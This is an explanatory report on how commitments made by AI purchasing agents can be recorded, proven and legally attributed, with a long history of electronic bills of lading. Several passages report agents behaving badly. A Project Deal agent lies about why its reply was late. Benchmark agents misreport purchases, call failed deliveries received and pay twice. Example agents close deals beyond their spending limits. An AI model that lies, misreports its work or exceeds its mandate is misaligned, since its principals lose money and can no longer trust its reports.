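# Trustworthy records of commitments made between autonomous AI agents

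## What a record of an agent's commitment must prove

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for someone else. It can compare suppliers, negotiate a price, place an order and pay. When two companies both use agents, they can reach an agreement and carry out part of it before anyone at either company has read it. The agreement then exists mainly as data on computers that the two companies control. If they later disagree about it, a judge, an arbitrator or an auditor has to reconstruct the deal from that data. Whether they can depends on what the companies recorded, how they recorded it and who kept the copies.

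An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. Its operator runs its software and servers, and may be a different party. For example, if a shop rents a purchasing agent from a software vendor, the shop is the principal and the vendor is the operator. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, which may have its own agent and operator. An agent owns nothing that a court could seize, so a record that identifies only the agent leaves an injured party with nobody to pursue. Legal rules, known as rules of attribution, must then determine which person or company is treated as having performed the agent's act.

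### Deals that agents already make

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company let AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and buy, at what prices, and what bargaining style they wanted. Each agent received a $100 budget and instructions based on the interview. A program in the company's Slack workspace then looped through the agents at random, letting each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents never went back to their humans for approval. In the market whose deals were to be honored, they struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

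Four copies of this market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median item cost $12. Yet people rated the deals Haiku made for them as no less fair. Only one of the four markets was real, and participants learned which one after answering a survey at the end.

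Project Deal's design happens to separate the record of an agreement from an obligation to carry it out. The same seller's agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer's agent for $65 in one run and $38 in another. Both conversations ended in a clear agreement, but at most one could require anyone to hand over the bike. That depended on which run the company chose, and the choice appears in neither conversation. Project Deal also avoided the worst problem of evidence, conflicting logs, because one company ran both sides' agents and the channel between them. Even its single log contained falsehoods. One agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely said its reply was slow because it had been moving into a new place.

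How much agents buy outside such experiments is harder to establish, since many of the figures come from companies that sell agent payments. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), university researchers in Hong Kong and mainland China, independently counted payments made through the x402 protocol. Under x402, an agent requests a paid web resource, receives a price, signs an authorisation and pays in a digital dollar token. Between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, the blockchain Base carried 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. The researchers then traced the money into and out of the wallets. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed group of wallets, and another 64% passed between wallets in one linked group. Genuine trade was between $187,861 and $20.3 million.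 The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a publicly listed service from outside any linked group.

Consumers also do little of their shopping through agents. Stripe, a payment company that sells an agent service and so has little reason to understate the number, recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. It had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same shopping days a year earlier, according to *New York Times* figures reported by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*.

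### An order for sensors

A trade purchase illustrates the difficulties. Suppose a retailer gives its agent a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do. The agent may spend up to $60,000, with approved suppliers only, within 24 hours. It negotiates with an approved supplier's agent and orders 2,000 sensors at $25 each, for a total of $50,000. The sensors go into a warehouse, which issues a receipt that a bank will accept as security for a loan.

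Each step leaves a different kind of record. The order and its acceptance record a commitment, a promise the other side may rely on. Here the supplier promises to deliver and the retailer to pay. The supplier's signed confirmation that the $50,000 arrived is a receipt, a record that a particular action took place. The warehouse's document is also a receipt in the everyday sense, but the bank cares about it because it starts a custody record, which tracks who holds or controls the goods and each handover. A payment receipt is still good months later, but a custody record is of little use to a lender unless it is current.

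### Binding, provable and auditable

A commitment is binding if the law holds someone to it. It is provable if a neutral third party can establish what happened. A series of actions is auditable if an outsider can check every step, including the undisputed ones. People often use "trustworthy" to cover all three properties, but a record can easily have one without the others.

Two traders who agree on a sale by phone may well have a binding contract that neither can prove. In the three dummy markets, anyone with the chat log could prove the bike deals were made, but nobody owed anything under them.

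An audit requires more than proof of one transaction. Suppose the retailer holds a perfect signed order for the sensors at $50,000, which is within the $60,000 daily limit. If the same agent had also bought $20,000 of cable from another approved supplier that afternoon, it would have spent $70,000 that day, and the sensor order would not show this. An auditor needs every order the agent placed in those 24 hours, and some assurance that none is missing.

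By contrast, anyone can inspect all the x402 payments on the Base ledger, which made Ling and colleagues' work possible. But the ledger does not record what the payer bought, because the seller stated its terms in a web exchange outside the ledger.

### What a dispute asks

Now suppose the market price of the sensors drops and the retailer refuses to pay, claiming it never agreed to this deal. Meanwhile, the supplier has borrowed against the warehouse receipt. An outsider who has to settle the matter needs answers to the following questions.

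| Question | In the sensor order |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | Did the order come from the retailer's agent, or from some other program or intruder using its account? |
| With what authority? | Did the $60,000 limit, the supplier list and the 24 hours all cover this order? |
| On which terms? | Do the price, delivery date and return rights in the two companies' versions match? |
| When? | Did the agent accept before its mandate ran out? |
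| Did both sides perform? | Did 2,000 working sensors arrive, and did $50,000? |
| Who controls the goods now? | Can the supplier, the retailer or the bank tell the warehouse to release them? |

AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, an April 2026 article from the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, gives a similar list and adds jurisdiction, meaning whose courts and whose law. It summarises a paper by Bridget McCormack, who heads the association, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. They expect courts and regulators to decide disputes over agents' transactions with doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, and the results to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. The association makes its money from resolving disputes, so it has an interest in persuading companies to plan for them. Even so, its account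 is more plausible than Anthropic's write-up, which says that legal frameworks for agents that transact "simply don't exist yet". A court hearing a claim over an unpaid invoice will apply existing contract law, and for that it will need the facts in the table.

Some of those facts depend on each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned, describes a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system while the agents are still negotiating. The agent, which checked its authority only once, at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer's record of the lower limit and the seller's record of the sale are both accurate, so the dispute is about when the limit and the sale took effect and whether the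 seller could have known about the change.

The problem is worse when the records conflict. Say the retailer's mandate expired at 9:00 on Tuesday. The retailer's log has the agent's acceptance at 9:04, and the supplier's log has it at 8:57. The retailer's copy of the terms allows returns within 30 days, and the supplier's copy does not. An arbitrator who receives both files has two consistent accounts and nothing in either file to show which is right. Each company controls its own machines and could have edited its log. Neither may have done anything wrong, since clocks drift, messages arrive late, and a program that gets no reply may send the same order twice. Reid and colleagues treat this as a general failure of deals between organisations, because each side can log its own agent but nobody can join the two sets of records without shared infrastructure. Outside evidence, such as a network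 provider's traffic data, may settle the question, but the parties are then paying experts to recover something they could have recorded at the time.

An agent's own account of a transaction is weak evidence of what happened. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 model configurations 80 purchasing tasks each, with simulated sellers and real payments, and compared every agent's expense report with the charges that had gone through. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. Ten of these failed mainly because the expense report was wrong, and twelve more mainly because the agent relied on wrong or untraceable data or reported a failed delivery as received. Sellers asked 108 times for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, and the agents paid again 52 times. All three researchers work for BlockRun, whose gateway carried the tests, so the company was studying its own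 line of business, although the purchasing tasks were graded mechanically. The graders found the errors by comparing the agent's report with the seller's quote, the settled payment and the delivery, none of which the agent had written.

In the sensor dispute, the supplier would similarly have a much stronger case if it held a copy of the terms bearing a mark that only the retailer could have made.

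### Hashes, signatures and keys

Digital signatures supply such a mark, and they start from a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. In a toy version, we write the order as the quantity followed by the price, 2000 25. We multiply the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, add up the results, and divide by 33. The remainder is the hash. For this order the sum is 2 + 10 + 30 = 42, so the hash is 9. If someone changes the price to $35, the sum becomes 47 and the hash becomes 14.

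To sign the order, the retailer needs a pair of keys, which are numbers. In the toy example, its secret key is 7 and its public key, which it gives to everyone, is 3. The agent raises the order's hash, 9, to the power of the secret key and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Nine to the seventh power is 4,782,969, which leaves 15, so the signature is 15. The supplier, or an arbitrator years later, can check it using only the public key and 33. They raise 15 to the power of 3 to get 3,375, divide by 33 and find a remainder of 9. That matches the order's hash, so the signature is valid. The same signature fails for the altered order at $35, whose hash is 14.

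The toy example is a miniature version of RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, and its small numbers make it useless in practice. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the secret key. An order for 2,000 sensors at $80 also has the hash 9, so a dishonest supplier could switch to that price and keep the retailer's signature. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, far too many for anyone to find a second file with the same hash by searching.

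In the dispute over returns, if the supplier can produce terms with no right of return and a valid signature of this kind from the retailer, the retailer can no longer claim that the supplier edited the file after it was signed.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature on a record does not prove that the record is true. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the record of its own agents' actions, but they note that signing commits the organisation to the record's accuracy without proving that the actions happened. For example, a supplier could sign a statement that it delivered 2,000 sensors when it had delivered none.

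A signature also identifies only the key that made it, not who controls that key. Each x402 payment on Base is authorised by the payer's signature, yet Ling and colleagues found that three wallets had made 27.1 million payments to themselves before all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025. In another group, a single funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one hub, and the hub sent 98% of its takings back to the funder. The researchers do not claim that one entity controlled every such group, because a company that manages wallets for many customers may legitimately fund them all from one treasury. They could not have settled the question from the signatures, which were as valid in these payments as in any others.

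A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signer had authority. Software that holds the retailer's key can sign an order for $90,000 as easily as one for $50,000, and so can a thief who copies the key. The signature doesn't prove when the order was signed either. If the signed order contains the time 8:57, the signer's software wrote that time, and the signature would still pass the check if the clock was wrong or the order was deliberately backdated.

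The warehouse receipt raises a problem that the order does not, because the supplier can pledge the same receipt to more than one bank. A copy of a signed file is identical to the original, and its signature is just as valid. If the supplier sends the receipt to one bank on Monday and another on Tuesday, each bank can confirm that the warehouse signed it, but neither can tell whether the other has already lent against the same sensors. A borrower who pledges a paper original has to hand it over. Sea carriers and their banks have long relied on this in the bill of lading, a carrier's receipt for cargo that usually entitles its holder to the goods. The shipping trade has spent some forty years trying to make electronic records work the same way.

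## Why electronic bills of lading took decades to spread

A bill of lading has three functions, and computers could take over the first two without much trouble. Suppose the supplier sends its 2,000 sensors to the retailer by sea. When the carrier loads them, it issues a bill stating the quantity, the condition of the goods and the loading date, which serves as a receipt. The bill also reproduces the terms of carriage, so it is evidence of the contract. Finally, it is a document of title, which means that whoever holds it is entitled to the goods. Fava (2021), in *Chip Off the Old Block*, recalls that an English judge in 1883 compared holding the bill to holding the keys to a floating warehouse.

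Title depends on the rule that the carrier releases the goods only in exchange for an original bill. If it gives them to anyone else, it may owe the lawful holder their full value. Once the retailer has the bill, nobody else can collect the sensors, so it can pay for them while they are still at sea. The supplier can keep the bill until the money arrives, and can sell the sensors elsewhere if it never does.

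Banks depend on the original even more than traders do. In a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller as soon as the seller presents the bill and the other agreed papers. The bank pays the $50,000, keeps the bill and hands it to the retailer only when the retailer pays. If the retailer goes bankrupt first, the bank can use the original to collect the sensors and sell them, whereas with a photocopy it would have only a claim against a bankrupt company. In an industry survey by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, for *The Use of Transport Documents in International Trade* (2003), 75% of respondents said they used transferable documents because a letter of credit or other financing required one. Only 25% mentioned plans to sell the goods in transit.

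Paper bills of lading are prone to fraud and delay. Carriers often issue several originals in case one gets lost in the post, which lets a dishonest seller pledge the same cargo to more than one lender. The bill also has to pass through every bank and trader in the chain, and ships now often arrive before it does. The carrier can then wait, at great expense, or release the cargo in return for a letter of indemnity, which is a promise to compensate the carrier if someone else presents the bill. Fava cites a 2014 test shipment by IBM and the Danish carrier Maersk that spent 10 of its 34 days waiting for missing documents.

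### SeaDocs locks the paper away

In the 1980s, Chase Manhattan Bank and Intertanko, an association of independent tanker operators, created a London registry called SeaDocs for bills covering oil cargoes. Todd (2019), in *Electronic bills of lading, blockchains and smart contracts*, dates the scheme to 1983, while a 1996 study by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, gives 1986 as its starting date.

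SeaDocs kept the paper bill, and only the notices of each sale travelled by computer. The carrier issued an ordinary bill, which went straight to SeaDocs, and SeaDocs gave the shipper a code. To sell the cargo, the shipper notified SeaDocs and passed part of the code to the buyer, who also sent SeaDocs a message. SeaDocs checked both messages, then recorded the buyer as the new owner in its register and on the paper bill. When the tanker arrived, SeaDocs sent a code to the carrier and to the last registered owner, who used it to claim the oil.

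The scheme had no reported operational difficulties and charged a fairly low fee, yet it closed within a year. UNCITRAL lists four explanations. Insurance for the registry looked expensive because nobody had settled who would pay for mistakes. Commodity traders did not want their deals in a register that competitors and tax authorities might inspect. The final buyers of the oil were reluctant to take bills from a body designed for middlemen and speculators. Other banks disliked having a competitor hold the register.

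That list does not include a lack of legal recognition, apart from the open question of liability. SeaDocs held a paper original as agent for everyone involved, so Chase could argue that the existing law on transferring bills applied. SeaDocs is therefore the closest thing to a trial of electronic transfer with most of the legal problem removed, but it is weak evidence because it was a single scheme that ran for under a year in one trade.

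### Bolero and its rulebook

In 1990 the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, published rules that replaced the paper bill with an electronic record and made the carrier the registrar. The carrier sent the shipper an electronic receipt and a secret code, and whoever had the current code could claim the goods or transfer the right to them. To make a transfer, the holder notified the carrier, which sent a description of the goods to the proposed new holder. If the new holder accepted, the carrier cancelled the old code and issued a new one.

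The cancellation is the important step because it makes every copy of the old holder's code useless. So an electronic system doesn't have to prevent copying, as long as everyone accepts one list of who the current holder is. The difficulty is choosing who keeps the list and persuading everyone to accept it. The 1990 rules gave the job to carriers without saying what a carrier would owe if its system failed, and the rules never won wide support.

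Bolero had an independent operator keep a central registry of who held the rights to each consignment. Bolero ran a trial with 26 users in 1995 and opened commercially in 1999. The current holder transferred its rights by sending a secure message that updated the consignment's record. Every member signed a contract, called the rulebook, agreeing to treat these messages as having the effect of a paper bill.

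Most such rulebooks depend on two devices of English law, attornment and novation. In attornment, the carrier acknowledges that it now holds the goods for the new holder. In novation, the new holder replaces the old one as a party to the carriage contract.

Four years after the launch, UNCTAD found that Bolero's bills did not yet appear to play a significant role in trade. The registry limited its liability for its own faults to $100,000 per user per incident, far less than a large cargo is worth. One respondent to UNCTAD's survey thought Bolero's biggest single disadvantage was that every party in the chain had to be a member. Another, who had joined, reported that "at present there is little interest".

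A rulebook also has a legal weakness that software cannot fix. Suppose the retailer holds a Bolero bill for the sensors, and a creditor of the supplier asks a court to seize them at the port. With a paper bill, the retailer could rely on general law, which applies to everyone, but the rulebook is a contract that the creditor never signed. Ioannou (2023), in *Is enabling legislation sufficient to promote the uptake of electronic paperless trading systems?*, notes that attornment softens the problem because it gives the new holder possession it can defend against outsiders. But some legal systems have nothing like attornment, and the goods may well be in one of those countries when the dispute begins.

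### Blockchain platforms and TradeLens

A blockchain seemed to remove the need for a registrar. It is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of, in which each new block of records contains the hash of the previous one. A carrier can issue a bill as a token, a unique entry on the ledger assigned to the shipper's public key. To pass the bill to a bank, the shipper signs an instruction that reassigns the token to the bank's public key. The computers check the signature, confirm that the shipper has not already transferred the token, and add the transfer to their copies. If the shipper then tries to send the same token to a second bank, the computers reject the instruction.

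The legal scholar Koji Takahashi argued in 2016 that traders could deal directly on an open platform, with no membership. Ioannou found that by May 2023 the mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities had approved ten electronic systems, seven of which used blockchain. In all seven, a company ran the service and users had to accept its rulebook, because somebody still had to supply the software that connected traders to the ledger. Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping magazine, reported in 2026 that many providers choose private blockchains, which give them tighter control over who can join.

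TradeLens was the most prominent of these platforms. Maersk and IBM announced it in 2018 as an open and neutral system for the whole industry, mainly for tracking cargo and sharing shipping data, and electronic bills were added later. In a 2021 circular, the London P&I Club, one of the shipowners' insurers, explained that a carrier issued the bill to the shipper as a structured digital document, while TradeLens recorded that the bill had been issued and saved an identifier for the document on its blockchain. The insurers approved the system on 24 March 2021. Twenty months later, Maersk (2022) announced that the platform would close. It said the partners had built "a viable platform" but the industry had not collaborated fully, and TradeLens had not become commercially viable.

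That explanation conveniently places the blame outside Maersk. Two competing carriers, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express, were working with TradeLens by June 2021 (IBM, 2021), so rivals' refusal to join doesn't fully explain the failure either. In *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, Najati (2025) blames weak engagement with participants, unclear governance and worries about confidentiality. Najati used a theory of how communities govern shared resources, so the analysis was likely to emphasise governance from the start.

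Ioannou gives a more concrete reason for distrust. Some shipping lines were expanding into logistics, where they competed directly with the freight forwarders who arrange shipments for cargo owners. A forwarder that joined a platform run by such a line would give a competitor information about its customers. The banks that distrusted SeaDocs because Chase ran it were in a similar position.

TradeLens is weaker evidence about electronic bills because they were a late addition to the platform. PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens* describes the platform's goal as bringing all of maritime logistics into a single system.

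### The membership requirement

Ioannou argues that the "membership requirement" explains most of this history. Anyone who wants to use an electronic bill must join a closed system, and can use the bill only with other members. A supplier with a paper bill can endorse it to a trader it met that morning. With an electronic bill, the trader must first join, accept the provider's terms, and make sure that its bank and its own buyer do the same. If one of them refuses, the parties generally have to convert the bill to paper and lose most of the benefit.

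Suppose half of all firms, chosen at random, have joined one platform. A direct sale involving only a seller, a carrier and a buyer could use it one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), because all three must be members. If the shipment also involved a trader and two banks, all six parties would be members only one time in 64. Firms that trade together tend to join together, so the true shares would be higher, but shipments with more parties should still be able to use the platform less often.

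In *25 years later*, a 2025 feature in the magazine *Global Trade Review*, Basquill contrasts the use of electronic bills in the metals and oil trades. Four mining groups had pledged to use them for a quarter of their seaborne trade in at least one commodity by 2025, and by July 2024 their average for iron ore was 25.1%. Oil traders had shown little interest. The head of metals trade finance at the trading company Trafigura gave two reasons: oil cargoes often pass through much longer chains of traders, and oil traders routinely use letters of indemnity, which let them deliver without the bill.

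Lawyers have a rival explanation. *Stumbling Into the Digital Era*, a University of Southampton thesis, concludes that, technical problems aside, the real obstacle was the legal difficulty of reproducing the paper bill's three functions, which existing electronic systems had solved only piecemeal. Fava also considers this the early platforms' most important failing. On this view, the platforms were closed clubs because the general law of most countries did not treat electronic bills as equivalent to paper, so traders had to sign rulebooks. They could stop once legislators changed the law.

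Ioannou argues that legislation would make only part of the rulebook redundant. Users would still have to join a system and accept its terms on price, confidentiality and liability. Experience since then mostly supports this view. Singapore has had such a law since 2021 and the UK since 2023, but Global Trade Review's *Digital trade finance* (2026) reported that transactions with digital trade documents still appeared limited between countries with supportive laws.

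Law still explains part of the delay, though. Only a handful of countries have passed comparable laws, so a bill that is valid where the ship loads may be useless where it unloads. Basquill also found that banks were likely to stay cautious until courts had tested the new statutes. The UK statute, for instance, recognises an electronic bill only if a "reliable system" manages it. A lawyer asked what would happen if hackers disabled a platform and a court then ruled that the platform had never been reliable. In that case, a bank might find that the bill it held there had never been legally valid.

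Others blame habit and weak demand. UNCITRAL's 1996 study quotes the International Academy of Comparative Law, which said the main obstacle was "traditional inertia" and called electronic bills "essentially, a business rather than a legal decision". The oil trade's preference for letters of indemnity fits that view. The bank UniCredit relied on such a letter when it paid for a cargo in a deal involving the Singapore oil trader Hin Leong. Hin Leong collapsed in 2020, and in 2023 a Singapore appeals court ruled that UniCredit could not recover its $37.2 million loss. Letters of indemnity remained common afterwards.

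Keeping to paper can also be sensible, however. Basquill quotes a finance lawyer who says most banks lend a smaller share of a cargo's value against anything other than an original endorsed bill. A trader who could borrow, say, 85% against paper would probably get a smaller loan against an electronic bill.

Ioannou's argument is the hardest to test because it is so broad. It treats legal uncertainty, cost, confidentiality and conflicting interests as "different aspects" of the membership requirement, so almost any obstacle counts as evidence for it. A narrower version, that everyone must join the same system, explains why long chains lag behind short ones and why a technically sound registry could close within a year. It explains less well why the use of electronic bills began to grow while the platforms were still closed to one another.

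### What firms said was stopping them

In UNCTAD's 2003 survey, 51% of respondents said that the infrastructure, the market or their trading partners were not ready, 44% said the legal framework was unclear or inadequate, and 25% thought electronic documents were not secure enough. Far fewer cited cost (12%) or confidentiality (10%), although the traders who avoided SeaDocs had cared a great deal about secrecy.

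The FIT Alliance, a group of trade bodies that promotes electronic bills, commissioned a similar survey in June and July 2022. Ioannou reports that 278 people from banks, carriers, forwarders, shippers and other firms in 66 countries took part. This time 73% cited problems with technology, platforms or interoperability (whether records made on one platform work on another), 63% said other parties weren't ready, and 55% cited the law.

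The two surveys offered different answers to different people, so these percentages don't show that any obstacle grew. They do show a new complaint about interoperability, which did not appear among the main obstacles in 2003, when Bolero had few competitors. By 2022 there were several platforms, none of which could pass a bill to another. A firm that wanted to reach all its partners had to join several, and its lawyers had to read and approve each rulebook.

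Survey answers that blame unready partners are also hard to take at face value, because each firm surveyed is itself an unready partner to another firm. If all the firms are waiting for each other, each can truthfully give that answer.

In *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption*, a March 2026 brief from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Chen and Li used a 2024 FIT survey to examine whether firms kept using paper because they knew too little about electronic bills. Firms that knew "a great deal" about electronic bills were more likely to use only paper (40.48%) than firms with "some" awareness (33.3%).

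The link between awareness and adoption depended on the type of firm. Among banks and other financial institutions, awareness had no measurable effect. Their main worries were regulatory uncertainty (17%), whether the rest of the trade finance network was ready (13%) and partners who still demanded paper (12%). Among carriers and shippers, each additional point on a four-point awareness scale was associated with 0.68 more points on a three-point adoption scale (paper only, mixed, electronic only).

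Chen and Li's survey data do not quite support their conclusion that the industry should spend its training money on carriers and shippers. Firms learn a great deal about electronic bills by using them, so adoption may produce awareness rather than the reverse, and a survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish the two. Their finding about banks is more robust. Well-informed banks that still do not adopt electronic bills presumably have reasons that training won't remove.

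### Counting electronic bills

Estimates of how far electronic bills have spread vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The most useful series comes from the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), a standards body whose members include many of the largest container lines. In *Interoperability Is Key to Accelerating eBL Adoption in Container Shipping* (2025), Mariana Bock-Losada, an officer of the association, estimates that about 11% of the roughly 45 million bills issued each year are electronic, or about five million.

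| Year | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1% | Bills issued electronically | Fava, from the DCSA |
| 2022 | Under 1.2% | Bills issued electronically | Ioannou, from the DCSA |
| 2024 | Under 5% | Container bills issued electronically | Basquill, from the DCSA |
| 2024 | 25.1% | Four mining groups' iron ore trade | Basquill |
| 2024 | About 50% | Firms that use any electronic bills | Chen and Li |
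| 2025 | About 11% | Container bills issued electronically | Bock-Losada |

The DCSA figures for 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025 all count bills, so they can reasonably be compared, but only roughly. Fava and Ioannou describe the two earlier figures as shares of all bills of lading, while the later ones cover only container shipping. The share also more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Bock-Losada does not explain how the DCSA counted. Other estimates for 2024 are close to the DCSA's. Lloyd's List's *Stuck on paper* reported that speakers at a September 2024 conference in Singapore put the share at no more than 6%.

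One plausible cause of the growth is a promise nine major carriers made in February 2023 to convert half of their original bills to electronic form within five years and all of them by 2030. Transfers between platforms cannot explain the rise before May 2025, when the first live one took place.

The 50% figure counts firms that use any electronic bills. Global Trade Review's *Half of firms eBL-ready but bank adoption lags, survey finds* reports that nearly 42% of firms used a mixture of paper and electronic bills, and 7.5% used electronic bills alone. A forwarder that handles one electronic bill and 10,000 paper ones counts as an adopter, so the figure is compatible with under 5% of container bills being electronic in the same year. Closed membership would produce such a gap, because a firm that has joined a platform can use it only when all its partners have joined too.

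Road transport is a useful comparison because its consignment notes are not documents of title, so nobody needs to hold the only original. According to Bitkom's *Digitale Frachtbriefe*, an October 2026 release from Germany's digital industry association, three quarters of logistics companies use digital consignment notes, but only 7% use them exclusively. Missing standards and poor acceptance among customs officers and drivers hold digital notes back, and 54% of the companies want the law to make them mandatory. Like the 50% figure, these percentages are shares of firms. They suggest that digital records spread more widely when no one has to transfer title, but that companies still keep paper for partners who want it.

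### What carries over to agents

Authentication (proof of who sent a message) was the easiest part of the shipping problem. SeaDocs tested its codes without reported difficulty in the 1980s, and digital signatures do the job far better. Legal recognition was harder because the parties could not create it themselves. Two companies that deploy agents can agree in advance that each will honour what its agent signs. That agreement will work between them but will do little against a lender or liquidator who never signed it.

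Interoperability became more important as platforms multiplied, and it may matter even more for agents, which are likely to deal with far more strangers than a shipping line does. If a retailer's agent buys from 40 suppliers on 15 platforms, nobody at the retailer will read 15 rulebooks. Shipping is only now solving this problem. DCSA's *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust* (2026) describes a network in which five platforms can exchange bills.

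Even a record that is authentic, legally valid and portable needs somebody willing to pay for it. Electronic bills could save the industry money as a whole, but *Electronic bills of lading*, by the transport insurer TT Club, points out that their fees pass along the entire supply chain, so the benefit to any one company is less clear. Records of agents' commitments may have a similar problem, because the party that will need a good record in a dispute is often not the one whose software writes it. For example, a signed copy of a retailer's mandate helps the supplier more than it helps the retailer, who would have to produce it.

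The comparison has an important limit, because most purchases by agents need no transferable original. The sensor order names its buyer and seller, and neither wants to sell the order to a third party. Extra copies are harmless and even helpful, since a company's altered copy will not match the others. Sea transport has long had a similar document, the sea waybill, which names who will receive the goods and lets the carrier deliver once that person proves their identity. In UNCTAD's survey, 85% of those who gave an opinion thought non-negotiable documents would be easier to make electronic than negotiable ones, and one respondent said it was "as simple as attaching scanned copies to an e-mail". Many shippers never needed a negotiable document. About a third of those who gave an estimate thought fewer than one in five of their negotiable bills ever passed to another party.

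An agent that buys data, software or office chairs is like a shipper with a waybill. It needs a record that both sides can prove, but it doesn't need to know who holds the only original. That matters when someone borrows against the goods or resells them before delivery, as the supplier does when it takes its warehouse receipt to a bank.

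## When a contract made by software binds a person or company

When the retailer's agent orders 2,000 sensors from the supplier's agent, neither agent becomes a party to the contract. A party must be able to own property, owe money and appear in court, and present law allows only people and organisations such as companies to do so. If the order is binding, it therefore binds the retailer and the supplier.

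The word "agent" can mislead here, because in the law of agency it means a person who acts on a principal's behalf, such as a broker or an employee with power to sign. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of US common law judges often follow, concluded in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and is only an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty equipment. UNCITRAL (2025) takes the same position on AI in the guide to its model law on automated contracting, which describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality".

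### The American statutes

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without an individual's review. This covers both a simple ordering website and an AI purchasing agent. In their official comments, the drafters noted that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

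Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The retailer therefore cannot avoid the sensor order by arguing that nobody read it. It might argue that nobody at the company intended this purchase, but the drafters wrote that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". On that view, the retailer formed its intention when it gave the agent a $60,000 limit and a list of approved suppliers.

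Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The section creates no presumption that an order from the retailer's account came from the retailer, so the supplier has to prove that the retailer's agent, not an intruder, sent it. A signed mandate makes this much easier. US sales law generally requires a signed writing for goods priced at $500 or more, and under Section 7 an electronic record with an electronic signature satisfies that requirement.

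Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because electronic agents formed it, so long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so the answer usually comes from state law.

Under these statutes, a retailer that refuses to pay because sensor prices have dropped has a weak case. If the supplier can prove where the order came from, the contract is as binding as one that two purchasing managers signed.

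### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template that states can copy into their own legislation. Under Article 5, which resembles UETA's section 14, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract on the sole ground that no person reviewed the system's actions. The court can still refuse for other reasons, such as fraud or illegality. Article 6 gives the same protection to terms written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing data, such as a sensor price tied to a live market index.

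Article 7 goes further than the American statutes because it identifies the person to whom a system's action is attributed. The parties' agreement comes first. If they trade on a platform whose rules attribute every order to the account holder, that rule applies between them. Without an agreement, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

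Suppose the retailer rents its agent from a software vendor. The vendor wrote the program and runs the server, but the retailer set the limits and will receive the sensors, so the order is the retailer's. If the software was defective, the retailer may have a claim against the vendor, but that is separate from what the retailer owes the supplier. Article 7 also prevents the retailer from disowning the order merely because the outcome was unexpected.

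As of late 2026, there is no sign that any state has enacted the model law. The 1 September 2026 version of UNCITRAL's status table (UNCITRAL, 2026) covers model laws up to one on digital identity from 2022 but has no column for automated contracting. This does not prove that no state has enacted the law, although UNCITRAL asks states to report enactments. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a draft statute that may help, as it is meant to make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt UNCITRAL's newer laws, including this one. Until states adopt it, Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, sees differing national laws as an impediment to cross-border trade in which AI issues the contractual declarations.

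### When the agent exceeds its limit

Suppose the retailer's agent ignores its $60,000 limit and orders 3,600 sensors for $90,000. If a human buyer had done this, a court would ask whether the buyer had authority. Actual authority is what the principal allowed, which here is up to $60,000. But the retailer would still owe the money if the buyer had apparent authority, meaning that the retailer's words or conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer could place the order. For example, the retailer might have paid for several earlier orders of that size without complaint.

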